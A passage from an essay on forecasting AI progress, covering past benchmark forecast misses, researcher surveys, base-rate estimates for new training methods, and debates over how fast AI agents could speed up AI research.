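| MMLU, June 2023 | Too low | More scale, in GPT-4 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Too low | A new method, reasoning training |
| Time horizon, 2025 to 2026 | Too low | A known method whose gains continued |
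| SWE-Bench Verified, 2025 | Too high | Wrong link from ability to score |
| Cybench, 2025 | Too low | Wrong link from ability to score |

Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU was already three points above the forecast. Chinchilla then reached 67.6% with about the same compute, and that improvement accounts for most of the first MMLU miss.

The time-horizon miss is more complicated because forecasters already knew about the new method. Reasoning models had been public for six months by March 2025, but forecasters didn't know whether they had brought a single jump or a lasting change in the slope. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and they were too low because the faster one continued.

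Todd also converted progress into scores incorrectly. When a test is still very hard, steady progress tends to multiply the score instead of adding a fixed number of points. A score that starts at 2% and doubles four times reaches 32%. Someone who saw the first doubling and expected two more points each time would predict 10%.

On Cybench, some respondents misjudged how hard the tasks were, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents expected scores to keep climbing towards 90%, but scores stopped near 81%. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the respondents' reasons were sound and couldn't fully explain the shortfall.

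Only one miss in the table is clearly due to compute, but that may be because forecasters rarely recorded how much compute they expected. We can't tell from a prediction of 72.5% on MMLU alone whether the forecaster expected a smaller model than GPT-4 or expected a model of that size to score lower than it did. By contrast, OpenAI knew both the compute and the method when it forecast GPT-4's performance, and its forecasts were nearly right.

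### Trend lines, experts and the small number of surprises

The 2022 tournament is the most direct comparison of extrapolation with judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasters against two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

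That comparison gives limited support for extrapolating AI scores, because its 38 questions included ones on energy prices and nuclear weapons, where little changed or the feared event didn't happen. Predicting no change would have missed all four of the AI results above, and MATH had hardly any trend to extend in 2021. Even for the time horizon, which had a long trend, Cotra's adjusted forecast beat the seven-month line. Steinhardt's list of expected improvements also worked well for one year, which suggests that knowledge of current methods helps most when past scores are few or flat.

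Most of the forecasts were too low, but comparing the sizes of the errors exaggerates the bias, because the forecasts were of the best score so far, which can never fall. When the best MATH score was 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most 5.8 points but too low by as much as 87.3. A fairer test is the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each result fell. By that measure, the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were still far too low, but the AI Digest's median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right.

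The misses are also not fully independent. Minerva's score on MATH surprised forecasters in both the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament. Reasoning training then raised scores at the Olympiad, on FrontierMath and on long programming tasks within about two years. Most of these tests have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. A forecaster's record on 20 such tests from the same two years would mostly show whether they had foreseen how much one method would raise scores.

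## Estimating when an unknown method will arrive

Some of the largest forecasting errors since 2021 happened because researchers introduced a training method that the forecaster hadn't allowed for. Forecasters can't name such a method in advance, but they can estimate how likely one is to arrive and how much it would change the trend. The ways of making these estimates have a mixed record.

### Asking researchers

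The obvious approach is to ask researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. Grace's team described nearly the same future in two ways, as "high-level machine intelligence", in which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and as "full automation of labor", in which they could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

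According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave high-level machine intelligence, which could do every task, a 50% chance by 2058, but on average they didn't give full automation of all occupations a 50% chance until 2138, 122 years after the survey. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the respondents put it about 80 years later. Their answers would not have changed that much with the wording if they had a settled view of the future.

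The answers also shift over time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for full automation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two, which probably explains much of the change. But among researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076, during three years of rapid progress.

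Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and expected 60% within ten years. The choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner and were more certain, perhaps because those who think it is near are more likely to attend.

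These surveys are even less useful for predicting methods, because respondents forecast what machines will be able to do, not how they will do it. A better question would be whether a new training method will raise the yearly gain on the ECI by at least half within three years. Unlike a forecast for 2116, the answers could be scored at the end of those three years.

### Counting past discoveries

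Another approach is to count the methods that changed the trend in the past. Suppose such methods arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate. If n of them arrived in the last T years, and the forecaster had no idea of the rate beforehand, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − (T / (T + t))^n

Fourteen years have passed since AlexNet appeared in 2012. If three methods changed the trend in that time, the chance of another within three years is 1 − (14/17)^3, or 44%. (The formula assumes a prior probability proportional to 1/rate. Treating the rate as known to be exactly 3/14 a year gives 47%, so this technical choice makes little difference.)

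What counts as a breakthrough makes much more difference.

| Methods counted | Number | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 1 | 18% |
| The transformer and reasoning training | 2 | 32% |
| Those two and AlexNet | 3 | 44% |
| Those three, diffusion models, mixture-of-experts and the 2022 rebalancing of parameters and data | 6 | 69% |

Each of these lists is defensible. Including AlexNet is also statistically doubtful, because the period begins in 2012 on its account. Counting it therefore guarantees at least one discovery and makes the rate look higher than it was. For anyone who accepts this objection, the better figure is 32%.

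The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a method's arrival. Reasoning training arrived in 2022 if dated by the publication of STaR, or in 2024 if dated by its effect on leading models. If future methods have a similar delay, the one that changes the trend in 2028 may already be in a paper that few people have noticed.

### When nobody has made the discovery before

Counting past discoveries doesn't work for a kind of discovery that has never happened, such as finding the better way of learning that Sutskever thinks people have. With n = 0, the formula gives a chance of zero.

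In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was to arrive by a given year. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He started from a rule by the mathematician Laplace. If something has failed to happen in n trials, and nobody knew beforehand how likely it was, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). AI research began in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

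But someone who had used the rule in 1956 would have expected AGI within the first year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible starting probability. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance for the next one is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v sets how much each failure counts. A small v means that failures quickly make the forecaster more pessimistic. Davidson preferred v = 1 and, as a central guess, N = 300. The chance for 2021 was then 1/364, and the chance by 2036 was 4%.

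The result depends mostly on N, and he called all his arguments for choosing its value fairly weak. One was that scientific fields often reach their ambitious goals. The median time to do so was 75 years in 11 examples, but these examples leave out the fields that failed. Another was that very few technologies have transformed work and society, which suggests a low yearly chance.

Davidson also tried defining trials by the amount of research done instead of by years. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, the central estimate rises to 8%, because the field was growing quickly. Defining trials by percentage increases in computing power gives 15%. After weighting the different versions, he settled on a probability of 8% by 2036 and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

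The main weakness of this approach is that its calendar-year version updates only on the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet. By the end of 2026, six more years without AGI have lowered the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though in those years AI systems won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Davidson noted in 2021 that the method leaves out such progress. He thought this made near-term estimates too high, because AI was then so far from AGI, but now it more plausibly makes them too low.

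### How long open problems stay open

Davidson had the best data for his comparison with mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) recorded when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved. The times to resolution fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. On such a curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.7% chance of being resolved in the next year, whether it is five years old or 200.

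AI Impacts warned that the result is probably biased. For instance, a conjecture proved within a month rarely becomes famous, so the list probably contains too many hard conjectures.

The year 2026 severely tested this base rate. Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open at the start of the year. A half-life of 100 years implies a 4% chance that at least one of the six is solved in a given year, and a 0.07% chance that two or more are. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Two months later, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), their proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

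The 0.07% figure assumes that solutions arrive independently, but both of these depended on the same advance in AI. The historical rate came from people working without such systems. Estimates for new training methods could have the same problem, since human researchers also developed every method in the table above.

### Recognising a good idea before testing it

If people could tell which ideas will work, a forecaster could search the existing literature for the next important method. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this ability by asking which of two ideas with the same goal had done better on a set of benchmarks.

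Groups of five experts spent over 45 minutes on each prediction. On ideas about language processing, they were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Two of the leading models of the time, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better, even with a tool that found related papers. But a model the researchers fine-tuned on earlier pairs of ideas was right 64.4% of the time on the experts' questions and 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, whose results it could not have seen in training.

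The need for this skill is growing because AI agents can produce far more ideas than anyone can test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar attempt with models of only 8 billion parameters, trained on results from public leaderboards.

Even a weak filter would speed up research. In a hypothetical case, 5 ideas in 100 work, and a filter lets through 64% of those and 36% of the rest. About 37 ideas remain, of which about 3 work, so each experiment is 1.7 times as likely to succeed. But the filter wouldn't give a forecaster a date, because it can only be applied to ideas that someone has written down, and an idea can be better than one rival without coming close to changing the trend.

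### Adding a new method to a scaling forecast

A forecaster who has estimated the chance that a new method will arrive can combine it with an ordinary extrapolation. Suppose the best AI system's score on an invented scale is 100 and rises by 10 points a year with current methods, and that a new method would add 5 points at once and double the yearly gain afterwards. Reasoning training had roughly this effect on the ECI.

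Without a new method, the score after three years is 130. If one arrives after t years, the score is

100 + 10t + 5 + 20(3 − t) = 165 − 10t

That is 165 if the method arrives immediately, 150 if it arrives halfway through and 135 if it arrives at the very end. If all arrival dates are equally likely, the three chances from the base-rate calculation give these forecasts:

| Chance of a new method | Average score | Median score | Score with a 10% chance of being exceeded |
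|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 134 | 130 | 148 |
| 44% | 139 | 130 | 158 |
| 69% | 144 | 143 | 161 |

With a 44% chance of a new method arriving, the score has a 90% chance of falling between 130 and 158. The average of 139 is a poor summary because there is only a 6% chance that the score will be within two points of it. The median is no better, since it is the same as if the forecaster had ignored new methods. Giving both outcomes and their probabilities is more informative.

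The real range should be wider, because the extrapolation also has errors and the size of the next method's effect is a guess. If the method's benefit grows with compute, the gain could be small at first and much larger later.

The rate of 10 points a year also has to come from a period without a trend-changing method. A line fitted to the ECI from 2023 to 2026 already includes the effect of reasoning training. Someone who extends that line and then adds a chance that a similar method will arrive counts part of the gain twice.

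### When AI systems do the searching

Every estimate so far assumes that research continues at its old pace. If AI agents multiply the arrival rate by m, the base-rate formula for three past methods becomes

1 − (14 / (14 + 3m))^3

Doubling the rate raises the chance of a new method within three years from 44% to 66%.

Companies are using agents more. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI figures showing that the 10% of its researchers who use AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth to more than $7,000 worth over the summer of 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Huxiu, the share of tasks lasting two to four hours that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between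 March and October. These figures measure how much work agents do, and spending seven times as much on agents won't necessarily produce seven times as many discoveries.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether better AI could keep speeding up progress even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. For that to happen in their model, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate was that each point had raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, although they saw ample evidence that this figure was rising.

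These percentages compound. The best models have been gaining 14 points a year, and over 14 points, 9% a point multiplies productivity by 3.3 and 15% a point multiplies it by 7.1. Research productivity could therefore triple in a year and progress would still slow down without more people and chips, because the remaining improvements get harder to find.

Experiments also limit how fast new methods arrive. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed, and the compute for experiments stays the same, ten times as much labour produces new methods only about 3.2 times as fast. With that speedup, the base-rate formula gives a 79% chance of a new method within three years. But that figure holds only if agents speed up the rare, large discoveries as much as the common, small ones, and there is little evidence so far that they do.

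### From proofs to training runs

AI results in mathematics went from rare to routine within months. Jakub Pachocki, quoted by overfeed.news, has suggested that OpenAI "could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He gave no probability, and "conceivably" makes this a weak claim. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss recently fell about seven times faster than before, which is consistent with an avalanche but also with a backlog of delayed work.

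Patel also shortened his forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He says that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high school competition, and that two years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

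Toby Ord objected that AI systems prove theorems but have shown very little ability to ask profound questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a new concept is often worth more to them than another proof. An AI company mainly wants a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands why. Current systems have persistence and wide reading, which may therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

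Patel gives the transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many already saw attention as a way to train faster and carry information across long passages. If large discoveries are new combinations of published ideas, agents that have read everything should find them sooner.

This is plausible, but it is much easier to see which ideas fit together once someone has combined them. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text from before 2016, give it a few dozen graphics processors and see whether it comes up with the transformer. Success would be strong evidence for Patel's view, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because a model trained only on older text would probably be less capable than today's models.

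The main difficulty with the comparison is that checking a training method takes much more compute than checking a proof. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, and a correct proof stays correct. But a training method that helps in a run of 10^19 FLOP may do nothing at 10^25, and one run at the larger size takes as much compute as a million at the smaller. Small runs also produce false positives. If agents test 1,000 useless ideas and 5% look good by luck, they have 50 apparent discoveries. Repeating the small runs would eliminate nearly all of these with little compute, but it wouldn't show which of the real improvements also work at scale. To find that out, developers need runs at several sizes, and eventually a large one.

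Follow-up advances would also come more slowly in AI. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that related techniques had solved other important problems within days of one influential result. In AI, the largest training runs take months, and companies don't publish their best methods for others to build on.

Some critics doubt that AI research has a reliable measure of success. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, discusses Cindy Wu's complaint that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat. He replies that pretraining already has such a measure, the loss on text kept out of training, and proposes broader tests, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods tend to spread beyond their first use. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, and early reasoning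 models for school mathematics and simple programming.

Loss is the easiest measure to check, but it works badly for judging changes to the training text, which have recently been the larger source of progress. Patel and Han therefore had to use noisier benchmark scores in the study that credited data with most of the gains in pretraining.

Patel's argument is most convincing for small improvements that agents can test with few resources and that still work at scale. The two agents in the NanoGPT contest had ideal conditions for finding such improvements, but they improved the record by only 2%. People had already worked on that problem for two years, so the result is weak evidence about less explored problems.

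Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026) interviewed Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up research through many tenfold improvements with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

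Patel predicted AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030, while Erdil predicted the automation of all work, so their forecasts are not directly comparable. Grace's surveys show that answers to such similar questions can be far apart.

Neither forecaster has a perfect record. Patel's estimate changed by years within about three months, which suggests he had little basis for the earlier one. Erdil admitted in a discussion published by Epoch AI that forecasts from November 2023 had been too pessimistic about mathematics, the field where AI then advanced fastest. An earlier Patel interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil's estimate also seems to have become much shorter.

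Some of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil will be testable soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
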